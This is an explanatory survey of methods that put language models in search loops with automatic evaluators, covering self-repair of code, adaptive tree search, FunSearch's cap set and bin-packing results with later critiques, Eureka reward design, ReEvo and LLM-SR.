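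Self-criticism may work better for style than for reasoning. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 revise short passages, their average coherence score rose from 6.19 to 7.67 out of 10. But GPT-4 also gave the scores, so this is weak evidence that the passages improved.

### Repairing programs with test results

With code, outside information is often easy to get. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) studies a loop in which a model writes a program and a computer runs it on tests. If the program fails, the model receives the error message or a case where the output was wrong, explains the failure, and writes a repaired version.

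"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" (2023) compared repairing programs with drawing the same total number of fresh ones, so *n* programs with *m* repairs each were matched against *n* + *nm* fresh samples. On 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well as fresh sampling when it wrote 10 programs and repaired each one once. When it wrote 2 programs and repaired each one 10 times, it did 0.97 times as well. Repair was most useful when there were many different programs to start from, probably because one of them was then more likely to be nearly right.

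These are small differences for a method that receives real test results. The count also omits the tokens used to write the explanations, which makes repair look better, but the overall trends were the same when Olausson and colleagues counted tokens. They suspected that the explanations were the bottleneck, so they had a stronger model, GPT-4, write them for GPT-3.5. With these explanations, GPT-3.5 did better than it did with its own explanations or with fresh sampling.

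GPT-4 repaired its programs more often when people explained the faults. Sixteen people explained the faults in 40 of its failed programs, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. Of these repairs, 52.6% passed all the tests, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 used its own explanations. On the hardest problems, the rate rose from 3.7% with its own explanations to 14.7% with human ones. On a quick reading, 32 of 80 explanations by GPT-4 were obviously wrong, compared with 7 of 80 by people. People also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

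The loop still depends on the model's judgments, but a wrong judgment does less damage here. If GPT-4 misdiagnoses a bug, the repaired program fails its tests and the search loses one attempt. In the crossword search, a wrong rating of "impossible" could remove the solution permanently, and in Huang and colleagues' experiment, a wrong review replaced a correct answer.

A model asked whether the two overlapping circles from earlier fit in the square may answer yes or no. The evaluator calculates the overlap and gets the same result every time. But it is only as reliable as its tests, and HumanEval's tests let some wrong programs pass. Within those limits, it makes sense to use the model's assessments to choose what to try next and the evaluator's results to choose what to keep.

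### Reasoning models, and when to start afresh

From 2024, developers built some of this search into the models themselves. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes how reinforcement learning led models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 to write longer chains of thought. In this training, the model attempts many problems, and replies that end in a correct answer become more likely. Reasoning models often check a result, abandon an approach and try another within a single reply. Tree of Thoughts needed a separate search program to do this. Huang and colleagues tested models that predate this training, so their results are weak evidence about current models. In 2026, a single prompt was sometimes enough to solve an open mathematical problem.

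A loop around the model can still help if it spends its calls well. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, let the scores decide whether to refine an existing program or write a new one. Their method, adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search, keeps every program in a tree. Programs written from scratch sit directly below the root, and each revision sits below the program it revises. Every node also has a "generate" option, which at the root means a fresh program and elsewhere means another revision of the program at that node. To choose where to make the next call, the system does the following:

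1. Start at the root.
2. For each branch below the current node, predict the score of the next program in that branch, as a probability distribution. Do the same for the generate option.
3. Draw one random score from each distribution and pick the option with the highest draw.
4. If that is the generate option, call the model. If it is a branch, move to the program at its top and repeat from step 2. A program with no revisions yet gets its first one.

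Choosing by random draws is called Thompson sampling. It favours options with high expected scores, but an uncertain option also wins sometimes.

One version of the method predicts the score *r* of a program in branch *j* as

*r* = α*ⱼ* + noise,

where α*ⱼ* is the quality of the branch, and the qualities of different branches vary around a common average μ. The generate option has no scores of its own, so its prediction is centred on μ and has a wide spread.

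Suppose μ is 0.5 and the standard deviations are 0.2 for branch quality and 0.1 for the noise. There is one branch so far, with four programs that score 0.8 on average. The predicted score is about 0.78, give or take 0.11, for the branch's next program and 0.5, give or take 0.22, for a fresh program. The fresh program then gets the higher draw about one time in eight. If the four programs had averaged 0.55, it would get the higher draw about 43% of the time. The real system estimates μ and the two standard deviations from the scores as the search goes on.

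Misaki and colleagues compared methods using GPT-4o, with up to 128 calls per problem. LiveCodeBench and CodeContest consist of programming-contest problems. In ARC-AGI, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It then applies the program to a new grid.

| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContest | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
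| Fresh samples only | 37.8% | 37.9% | 15.0% |
| Repeated revision only | 37.8% | 30.1% | 8.7% |
| Standard tree search, five new programs per expansion | 36.7% | 37.5% | 9.0% |
| Adaptive branching (the version above) | 38.9% | 40.6% | 12.3% |

Adaptive branching had the best average rank across these three tests and the same three with another model, DeepSeek-V3. But it led by one to three percentage points on the contest problems, and fresh sampling did better on ARC-AGI with both models. Adaptive branching overtook fresh sampling on ARC-AGI only in a longer test with DeepSeek-V3 and up to 512 calls, where the gains from fresh sampling levelled off. Repeated revision, which never starts from scratch, did badly on ARC-AGI throughout.

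Sakana AI, which developed the method, also tested it with OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on 120 puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2. With 250 calls per puzzle, fresh sampling solved 23% and adaptive branching 27.5%, a difference of about five puzzles. A version that also chose among three models solved over 30%.

In these figures, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the 250 programs was right. When limited to two answers per puzzle, the three-model system solved 19.2%. The search scored programs by how many example pairs they reproduced, but a program can reproduce all of them and still get the new grid wrong.

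## December 2023: FunSearch and new mathematical constructions

In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, only the evaluator judged candidate programs. In December 2023 the researchers reported that FunSearch had found a larger cap set, an object from pure mathematics, than anyone had constructed before, as well as better rules for packing items into bins. The mathematical results have held up well, but later work has narrowed the claims about bin packing.

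### The cap set problem

A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three sum to zero. Each vector is a list of *n* entries, each 0, 1 or 2. Addition works position by position and keeps only the remainder after division by 3. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. With (2,2) added, they would no longer form one, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which reduces to (0,0).

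The problem is to find the largest cap set for each *n*. Mathematicians know the exact size only up to *n* = 6, where it is 112. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors, and about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 of them. Checking one choice is easy. For any two vectors, exactly one other vector brings the sum to zero, so a computer only has to look up whether that vector is in the set for each of the 130,816 pairs.

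### One function in a fixed skeleton

FunSearch works best when the user writes most of the program in advance. This fixed part is the *skeleton*. For cap sets, it goes through all the vectors in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a zero-sum triple. The model may change only the function that assigns the priorities:

```
def solve(n):
    capset  = []
    vectors = all lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2
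    sort vectors by priority(v, n), highest first
    for v in vectors:
        if no two members of capset sum to zero with v:
            add v to capset
    return capset            # score = number of vectors

def priority(v, n):          # the only part that evolves
    return 0.0
```

Every set built this way is a valid cap set, so a poor priority function lowers the score but can't break the rules.

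The starting function gives all vectors the same priority. The skeleton then takes them in dictionary order and ends up with exactly the vectors that contain no 2. There are 2ⁿ of these, which makes 8 in three dimensions and 256 in eight. For three dimensions, a better function is easy to write by hand:

```
def priority(v, n):
    return 1.0 if v[2] == (v[0]**2 + v[1]**2) % 3 else 0.0
```

Nine vectors, including (1,1,2), satisfy this equation, and no three of them sum to zero. The skeleton accepts all nine, the maximum possible in three dimensions.

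The priority function ranks every vector before the skeleton adds the first one, so it can't take into account which vectors are already in the set. The researchers also tried functions that could do this, but the results were no better. They considered theorem proving to be outside the method's scope because they saw no good way to score a partial proof.

### From two parents to a new candidate

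FunSearch generated candidate programs with Codey, a Google model based on PaLM 2 with extra training on code. The researchers didn't train it on their problems. They chose a fast model over a slower, better one because each search needed many samples.

One turn of the loop goes as follows:

1. Pick one of ten islands (separate parts of the archive) at random, and draw two parents from it.
2. Put both in the prompt. Name the lower-scoring one `priority_v0` and the higher-scoring one `priority_v1`.
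3. Add the first line of a function named `priority_v2`, and have the model complete it four times.
4. Run each new function in the skeleton. For cap sets, the limits are 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory.
5. Discard any function that fails, and store the others on their parents' island.

The prompt contains no scores or error messages. Its functions are numbered by version, so they look like a series of improvements, which the model continues. The evaluator rejects any function that calls an earlier version, because such a function could score well by copying that version's answers.

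The ten islands each begin with a copy of the starting program and evolve separately. Every four hours, the system ranks them by their best program, empties the worst five, and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This replaces searches that have got stuck with new ones that start from a better program, while the surviving islands continue to explore different approaches.

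Within each island, FunSearch groups programs into clusters with identical scores on every test input, for example the same cap set size in each dimension tested. Programs in a cluster often do the same thing with different code. Without clusters, FunSearch would choose versions of a function with a thousand near-copies as parents about a thousand times as often as an equally good function with none.

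The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives the probability of choosing cluster *i*, whose score is *sᵢ*, as

*pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*/*T*),

where the temperature *T* depends on the number *n* of programs stored on the island so far:

*T* = *T*₀ × (1 − (*n* mod *N*)/*N*), with *T*₀ = 0.1 and *N* = 30,000.

This temperature has nothing to do with the one that controls the model's choice of tokens. It falls steadily from 0.1 towards 0 as the island receives 30,000 programs, then jumps back to 0.1. Suppose an island has three clusters, with scores of 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2:

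| Programs stored | *T* | Score 8.0 | Score 8.1 | Score 8.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.10 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 45,000 | 0.05 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 57,000 | 0.01 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Weaker clusters supply about a third of the parents early in each cycle, but nearly all parents come from the best cluster near the end.

The effect depends heavily on the scale of the scores. If the formula uses raw cap set sizes, a cluster that scores one vector higher than another is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen, even at the highest temperature. FunSearch then almost always picks the best cluster, so variety has to come from the islands and from different programs within the same cluster.

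After choosing a cluster, FunSearch draws a program from it at random, with shorter programs more likely. This makes later prompts shorter and favours simple rules over complicated ones that do equally well.

### A larger cap set in eight dimensions

The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 vectors. FunSearch found one with 512, but only in 4 of 140 runs. In dimensions three to seven, it matched the largest known sizes.

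The winning program helped the researchers understand the set by revealing a pattern that an unordered list of its 512 vectors would have hidden. The program added vectors in the order set by its priority function: first 128 with no zeros, then 256 with four non-zero entries each, then 128 with five.

There are 256 vectors without zeros, so the set contains exactly half of them. To find out which half, the researchers went back to the code, which gave a lot of weight to three comparisons, each between an entry near the start of the vector and its mirror image near the end. They found that the set contains exactly the zero-free vectors in which at least two of these three pairs match. Similar rules for the other vectors let them write out the whole construction by hand. They noticed that it resembles the Hill cap, the known 112-vector set in six dimensions.

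### How a symmetry raised the capacity bound

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap set grows as the number of dimensions increases. Concatenating every vector of one cap set with every vector of another gives a cap set whose dimension is the sum of theirs. The 112-vector cap set in six dimensions, combined with itself, therefore gives one with 112² = 12,544 vectors in twelve dimensions, a growth factor of 112^(1/6), or about 2.1955, per dimension. The *capacity* is the highest growth factor per dimension that any construction can approach.

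By this measure the new 512-vector set is no improvement, since 512^(1/8) is 2.1810 and the record in 2023 was 2.2180, from Fred Tyrrell's *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022). The proven upper limit was about 2.756.

The better constructions combine small cap sets according to a list of recipes called an *admissible set*. Each recipe is a vector of *n* entries, and each entry selects one of three small collections for that position. Exactly *w* entries are non-zero, and no two recipes have their zeros in the same places. For any three recipes, there must also be a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two zeros and a non-zero number. An admissible set can have at most one recipe for each way of placing the zeros. Researchers write I(*n*, *w*) for a set that reaches this maximum and A(*n*, *w*) for one that may not.

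FunSearch built admissible sets with the same kind of greedy skeleton, and found a full I(12,7). This raised the bound only to 2.2184, but the code revealed a useful symmetry. The priority function compared entries four places apart, so it treated positions 0, 4 and 8 as one group, 1, 5 and 9 as another, and so on. Rotating the three entries within a group didn't change a vector's priority.

To make the pattern clearer, the researchers continued the search with a score that also subtracted a millionth of a point for each high-priority vector that the skeleton had to leave out. This favoured functions that described the set more exactly. The researchers then confirmed on the set itself that rotating the entries within any of the four groups left it unchanged.

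They rewrote the skeleton to build only sets with this symmetry. Each group of three entries then needs one of 7 patterns instead of one of 27 combinations. For 24 entries, this cuts the number of possible vectors from 282 billion to 5.8 million, even before fixing the number of zeros. The smaller search space made larger admissible sets possible:

| Admissible set | Recipes | Lower bound on capacity |
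|---|---|---|
| I(11,7), Tyrrell | 330 | 2.2180 |
| I(12,7), no symmetry imposed | 792 | 2.2184 |
| I(15,10), symmetric | 3,003 | 2.2194 |
| A(21,15), symmetric | 43,596 | 2.2200 |
| A(24,17), symmetric | 237,984 | 2.2202 |

FunSearch's search loop found an unexpected regularity, but it could not rewrite its own program skeleton. Most of the gain came after people read the generated code and changed the problem.

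For comparison, the researchers gave the task to a SAT solver, a standard tool for finding values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. They ran 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each. The solver got as far as I(9,5) without hints and I(11,7) with Tyrrell's hand-made restrictions.

Others have since beaten the bound. *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reached 2.2203 with a still larger symmetric set, A(27,19), also found by a language model in a loop. The mathematician Eric Naslund then announced a bound of 2.22175. In November 2026, Lu proved a bound of 2.2292 in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*. Lu's improvement over Naslund's bound is more than three times FunSearch's improvement over Tyrrell's.

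Lu used a different construction, whose building blocks may contain zero-sum triples as long as combining them leaves none in the final set. Tyrrell had already calculated that admissible sets could not give more than about 2.233 with the six-dimensional cap sets he used, and he didn't expect a computer search for more admissible sets to help much. FunSearch closed about a seventh of the gap to that limit.

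### Online bin packing

The second application was a practical packing problem. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two simple, standard rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the bin that would have the least room left.

In FunSearch's version, the evolving function gives every bin a score, and the skeleton puts the item in the highest-scoring one. The search began with best fit. The researchers evolved one rule on items with sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, for bins of capacity 150. They evolved another on sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles the data in many real scheduling problems. The table gives the percentage of extra bins each rule used, compared with a lower limit on what any method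 could achieve with all the sizes known in advance:

| Test data | Items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (even spread) | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

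The training data for the first rule had only 120 items per problem, so its growing lead on larger problems shows that it didn't just memorize the training problems. The result was also repeatable, since all ten runs on Weibull data produced a rule that beat both standard ones.

Several of the evolved rules either fill a bin almost completely or leave plenty of room in it. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives when one bin has 69 units free and another has 90. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves 19 units, which no later item can use because no item is smaller than 20. The FunSearch rule puts it in the second bin and leaves 40 units.

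### What the ablations and costs show

The researchers tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time and repeating the search for the symmetric I(15,10). They ran each version five times and plotted the progress of the runs up to about 2.5 million programs.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One parent per prompt | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
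| Every sample from the starting prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton for the priority function | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, in place of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutation in place of a model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs of each version are too few to rank them by successes alone. If the full system and the single-island version were equally good and two of their ten runs succeeded, both successes would come from the full system 22% of the time. The average set sizes are more informative. They were much lower without the skeleton, and also when all the samples came from the starting prompt. Sampling only from the starting prompt is best-of-N sampling, so with this model and problem, millions of independent attempts did worse than building on earlier results.

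Random mutation did worse than either language model. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run was at least 240 vectors short of the full 3,003. The researchers had designed the mutations by hand with FunSearch's best programs in mind, and kept finding operations they had forgotten to include. Still, random mutation did better than they expected, which they attributed to the skeleton and the evolutionary procedure. StarCoder didn't find the full set, but its best results were good enough to beat Tyrrell's bound.

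Finding the full I(15,10) took about two million programs. The researchers estimated that repeating such an experiment with StarCoder would take two days on 15 GPUs and five ordinary servers and cost $800 to $1,400. If each of the 140 cap set runs had cost that much, the total would have been $112,000 to $196,000 for four successes.

### Why short programs favour regular solutions

A search through short programs can reach only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. There are roughly 10³⁹⁵ texts of 200 characters, and each can produce at most one set when placed in the skeleton. Together they cover at most one in 10³⁸⁴ of the ways to choose 512 vectors in eight dimensions. Restricting the search to short programs helps only if good solutions are far more common among the sets they can produce than among all possible sets.

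*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives the same reason for expecting this as Georgiev and colleagues did later, which is that good solutions tend to be regular. FunSearch looks for objects of low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object. The best evidence comes from the first admissible set. Fewer than 1% of full I(12,7) sets have the rotational symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full set without the symmetry being specified found a symmetric one.

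The experiments didn't separate three possible causes of the preference: programs can express regular objects briefly, the choice of parents favours short programs, and a model trained on human code tends to write the kind of loops and comparisons that people write. They do show that searching among programs isn't enough by itself, since random mutation also searched among programs in the same skeleton and fell short.

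The researchers believed that the model made little use of the problem's context and mostly supplied small variations, with an occasional interesting idea.

### The packing rules on other data

The bin-packing results are open to a different objection. First fit and best fit make no assumptions about item sizes, whereas FunSearch evolved its rules on samples from the same distribution as the test data. To test the rules on other data, *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) compared three FunSearch rules and two from a later system with five hand-designed ones, on 6,064 problems from 12 collections.

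Best fit came first overall, using 5.85% more bins than the lower limit on average. The FunSearch rule evolved on evenly spread sizes came second, though it didn't win outright on any collection. The FunSearch rule for Weibull data came last, with 113.21% more bins than the limit. Adjusting the numbers in the evolved rules made little difference.

Sim and colleagues also repeated the tests on data like FunSearch's own, where its rules kept their original advantage. This suggests the rules are specialized for that kind of data. Such a rule might be useful to a company that always packs the same mix of items, but these rules don't replace best fit in general.

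Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, questioned whether the rules were interpretable or amounted to discoveries. The rule for evenly spread sizes has eleven branches, but several never affect a decision. In practice, if an item fits in a bin with at most 7 units left over, the rule puts it there. Otherwise, it uses the first bin where more than 21 units would remain.

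The Weibull rule was much harder to understand. It is only a few lines long, but one of them subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to work out its behaviour by experiment. They found that it follows nearly the same strategy, with a threshold of about 20 that appears nowhere in the code.

They then wrote the strategy as a rule with two adjustable thresholds, *a* and *b*:

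1. If the item would leave at most *a* units in some bin, use the bin where it fits most tightly.
2. Otherwise, use a bin where it would leave at least *b* units, chosen by a standard rule such as first fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

With *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, the simple rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on evenly spread item sizes. On Weibull data, it improved on FunSearch's rule by 0.12% with *a* = 1 and *b* = 21. Finding good thresholds took minutes on a laptop. Like the evolved rules, the simple rule has to be adjusted for each distribution and does badly when there are few items.

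Herrmann and Pallez could find no earlier research on these distributions, so beating best fit on them may have been easier than it looked. They concede that knowing a better rule existed probably helped them find theirs. The FunSearch team had also described the basic strategy in words in 2023, so people had learned something from reading the code. The criticism is fair for bin packing, but it doesn't affect the cap set results. Those were records on a problem mathematicians had studied for decades, and anyone can check them.

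### Mathematicians repeat the experiment

Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, rebuilt FunSearch for mathematicians without large computing budgets. Jordan Ellenberg had worked on the original, so this was not a fully independent test. They ran the eight-dimensional cap set problem eight times with each of seven models, at $0.50 to $20 per run. The best of the 56 runs reached 448 vectors, well short of the original's 512, although the record-breaking program may have been in some of the models' training data.

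More expensive models were not consistently better. Two of the cheapest, at $0.50 and $0.80 per run, found the sets of size 448, while GPT-4o, at $20, found none larger than 397. This fits the FunSearch team's view that the model mainly supplies variations, although all seven models are now old.

Longer runs didn't help much either. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, eight short runs costing $4 in total matched or beat a single $25 run on all three problems tested. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest that the model may be influenced too much by its earlier programs, which keep reappearing in the prompt. If so, it is better to spend the money on new runs than on extending an old one.

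Zhai and colleagues found the 512-vector set more often, in 3 of 5 runs, but found no larger set. In their system, the model marks parts of a program as adjustable and lists alternatives for each, and a conventional search then tries combinations. One call to the model can therefore produce many candidates, and good results typically took fewer than 20,000 calls. However, their success rate can't be fairly compared with FunSearch's 4 in 140 runs, because they prompted the model to look at relationships between an entry and its mirror image, a pattern that people had found in FunSearch's program.

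Ellenberg and colleagues also tested how much the skeleton matters, using the problem of placing as many points as possible on a grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. One skeleton started with an empty grid and added points in order of priority, while another started with a full grid and removed them. These are mathematically equivalent ways to pose the problem, but the functions evolved for removing points did worse on average than random removal.

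Requiring the solution to be symmetric raised the best result on a 32 × 32 grid from 46 points to 52, where the best possible answer is 56. On a 64 × 64 grid, it raised the result from 86 to 96, which the original skeleton reached only with more computation.

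## 2023 to 2025: feedback that says more than a score

FunSearch ranked the two parents in its prompt but included no scores or error messages, so the prompt didn't explain why one was better. FunSearch could still get through millions of bad candidates because each ran in seconds. Candidates for other problems take much longer to score. Testing a reward function for a robot, for example, requires training a controller from scratch. From 2023, researchers working on such problems gave the model more information about each result so that it would need fewer attempts.

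### What a total score leaves out

In the earlier example of two circles in a square, the candidate with two circles of radius 0.3 on the diagonal had the right layout but scored 0 because the circles overlapped. The table lists six kinds of feedback a system could give on such a problem.

| Kind of feedback | Example | What the model can infer | Length in the prompt | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
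| Validity error | "The circles overlap by 0.034" | The layout may be fine and the radii slightly too large | A line, or a page for a long traceback | The program may fail far from the actual mistake |
| Failing cases | "Valid for 2 circles, invalid for 5 and 7" | Which inputs the program handles badly | Grows with the number and size of the cases | The model may write special code for the cases shown |
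| Scores by component | "Sum of radii 0.6, overlap 0.034" | Which part needs to change | A line per component | Improving one component can lower the total |
| Execution trace | The position and size of each circle after every step | The step at which the program went wrong | Often longer than the program | Irrelevant detail can hide the cause |
| Comparison | Two programs marked "worse" and "better" | Which differences might matter | A second complete program | The programs may differ in many ways, or the better score may be luck |
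| Written diagnosis | "Keep the diagonal and shrink the radii" | What to try next | A sentence or two, plus a model call to write it | The diagnosis may be wrong, and later prompts may repeat it |

Ordinary code can produce the errors, failing cases, component scores and traces, so these are as reliable as the evaluator. But a language model usually writes the diagnosis, and Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations of faulty programs were often wrong.

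### Training curves for every reward term

Simulated robots often learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward function that scores their actions. They often reach the real goal too rarely to learn from it. For example, a robot hand that moves at random will almost never turn an object to the right angle. Engineers therefore add reward terms for partial progress and adjust them by trial and error.

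*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write these reward functions as Python code. GPT-4 received a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, and wrote 16 candidates. The system trained a controller with each one and scored the controllers on the real goal. The best candidate became the parent for the next 16. Each task got five runs of five rounds each.

Each reward function had to return its terms separately. The system recorded every term at ten points during training and put the values in the next prompt, along with the task score. For a humanoid robot learning to run, the message included these values:

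| | 1st point | 4th | 7th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed | 1.05 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Reward for upright posture | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Task score | −0.05 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |

The task score alone would not have shown that, by the end, the robot earned about 60 times as much reward for speed as for posture. The prompt also included advice to rescale any term much larger than the others, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changed. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for using energy. It changed the speed term from e^*v*, where *v* is the forward speed, to e^(*v*/5). At the speed that had earned 204, the robot would now earn about 2.9, compared with 1.1 for posture. The best task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

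Another message shows how such feedback can mislead. A reward function for a robot hand had a single term, which rewarded turning an object towards the target angle. Its value quickly reached about 0.3 and stayed there, while the number of consecutive successes climbed from 0 to almost 9. According to the prompt, a flat term was one that training couldn't improve, but this one was clearly working.

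GPT-4 kept the term and added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. But above the threshold speed of 5, the penalty shrank as the speed increased. It was e^(−10(speed − 5)), which is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and almost zero at 6. The best result still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, though some of that gain may be luck because the system trained only one controller for each intermediate reward function.

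To test the detailed feedback, Ma and colleagues removed the values of the separate terms and returned only the task score at each point. The average result on nine tasks, measured relative to reward functions written by experts, fell by 28.6%, and it fell further for the more complicated robots. Only the feedback changed, so this is good evidence that the terms' training curves helped GPT-4.

The full system's final reward functions beat the experts' on 83% of 29 tasks. Two rounds of 16 candidates also did better than 32 first attempts. In a separate test, a person's comments on how the humanoid ran replaced the automatic message. These comments covered an aspect of its running that the task score didn't measure. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting gait, although it was slower.

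### An idea beside each program

*Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) stored a short description of each program's strategy with its code. The main test was online bin packing, with GPT-3.5 proposing the programs. One prompt contains five programs with their descriptions, and instructions to identify what they have in common, describe a new rule in one sentence, and then write the code. Other prompts are for writing a program as different as possible from its parents, changing the parameters, or simplifying the program.

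A description takes up only a sentence per parent, and with it the model doesn't have to work out the strategy from the code. But the model writes the description before the evaluator has run the program, so it says what the program is meant to do and contains no information about the result. It can also be vague: the description of the best packing rule mentions a "dynamic adjustment" and "different parameter settings", which would help a reader very little.

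Liu and colleagues compared four versions, with three runs of each. The table gives the percentage of extra bins over a lower limit:

| Shown to the model | Written by the model | Extra bins |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 2.57% |
| Ideas | An idea, then code in a separate call | 2.13% |
| Ideas and code | An idea, then code in a separate call | 0.85% |
| Ideas and code | An idea and code in one reply | 0.66% |

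The full system did much better than the version with code alone. The gain could come from showing the model earlier ideas or from making it plan before it writes code, as in chain-of-thought prompting. The second and third rows differ only in whether the model sees the parents' code as well as their ideas. The ideas-only runs ranged from 1.00% to 3.72%, while the runs with both ranged from 0.76% to 1.00%, so the ideas alone were a poor substitute for the code.

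### Comparing two programs

A language model can also look at two programs and suggest why one did better. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReEvo*, built a loop around such comparisons. One of their problems was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The evolving function rated every link between two cities, and a standard search method used the ratings to build routes. Each round had five steps:

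1. Pick pairs of programs with different scores.
2. For each pair, show a model both programs, marked as worse and better, and ask for a hint in under 20 words. This is the short-term reflection.
3. Ask for a new program, based on the pair and the hint.
4. Combine the new hints with the previous summary into a new one of under 50 words. This is the long-term reflection.
5. Ask for several variations on the best program so far, using the summary.

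For example, if the worse program rates a link by 1/distance and the better one by 1/distance², a sensible hint is to penalise long links more heavily. Comparisons can also reveal something about the problem. In some tests, Ye and colleagues hid what the problem was and called the distances "edge attributes". In one example, the model correctly inferred the goal from a pair of programs.

A hint is short, but the call that produces it has to include both programs in full. Real pairs also tend to differ in more than one way, so the model has to guess which difference mattered.

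The ablations give mixed evidence. The table shows average route lengths for 100 cities, where lower is better:

| Version | Problem described | Problem hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 8.40 ± 0.02 | 8.96 ± 0.82 |
| No short-term reflections | 8.46 ± 0.01 | 9.05 ± 0.83 |
| No long-term reflections | 8.61 ± 0.21 | 9.32 ± 0.71 |
| No variations on the best program | 8.83 ± 0.09 | 9.34 ± 0.96 |
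| Independent samples | 8.64 ± 0.13 | 9.74 ± 0.54 |

Removing the short-term reflections made routes less than 1% longer when the problem was described to the model. When it wasn't, the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. The long-term reflections seem to matter more, but that may not be due only to the model's own feedback. When the problem was described, the summary began with two tips written by people, one of which was to set the ratings of unpromising links to zero, and removing the long-term reflections may have removed these tips too.

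A second experiment tested the short-term reflections more directly. The system generated chains of 40 programs, three with reflections and three without. It based each program on the two before it, with no selection. On routes through 50 cities, the average length was 6.53 with reflections and 12.08 without.

The scores of successive programs were also more closely related. Ye and colleagues measured this with the correlation length,

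*l* = −1 / ln|*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between the score of one program and the next. The average was 1.28 with reflections and 0.28 without, which correspond to correlations of about 0.46 and 0.03. Selection depends on this relationship, because choosing a good parent is pointless if its score has nothing to do with the scores of its descendants.

These averages include the worst programs, whereas a search keeps only the best, so reflections may prevent many bad candidates without making the best one much better. This would matter most when testing a candidate takes a lot of time or computation. Ye and colleagues allowed only 100 evaluations per search, and they warn that allowing more could hide the benefit. In a small chip-design problem, one evaluation took over 20 minutes, while a model call cost about $0.0003. *MuEvo* (2026) kept this kind of reflection in a system that evolves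 several parts of a solver together.

### Fitting the constants before scoring

Feedback can also become more useful without becoming longer if the score measures the right thing. *LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) applied this to finding equations that describe scientific data. An equation has a form, such as *y* = *ax*², and constants, such as *a* = 3. Language models can suggest many useful forms from science but are bad at predicting constants to several decimal places.

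Suppose the true equation is *y* = 3*x*², and the data are the values 3, 12 and 27 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The score is the average squared error, so lower is better here:

| Candidate | Error with guessed constant | Error with fitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| *y* = *ax*² | 130.7 (*a* = 1) | 0 (*a* = 3) |
| *y* = *bx* | 16.7 (*b* = 8) | 16.3 (*b* ≈ 7.71) |

With guessed constants, the straight line scores better than the right form, so the search would discard the right form. In LLM-SR, the model writes the equation as a Python function with placeholders for the constants. A standard numerical optimiser then fits these constants to the data before the evaluator calculates the error, so a bad score usually means that the form is wrong.

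One test concerned an oscillator whose acceleration depends on its position *x* and velocity *v*. The first prompt described the problem, included the evaluator's code, and gave a simple linear equation as the starting program. Later prompts contained the better equations found so far, which the system stored on islands and selected much as FunSearch did. The prompts left out the data, so they didn't grow with the number of measurements.

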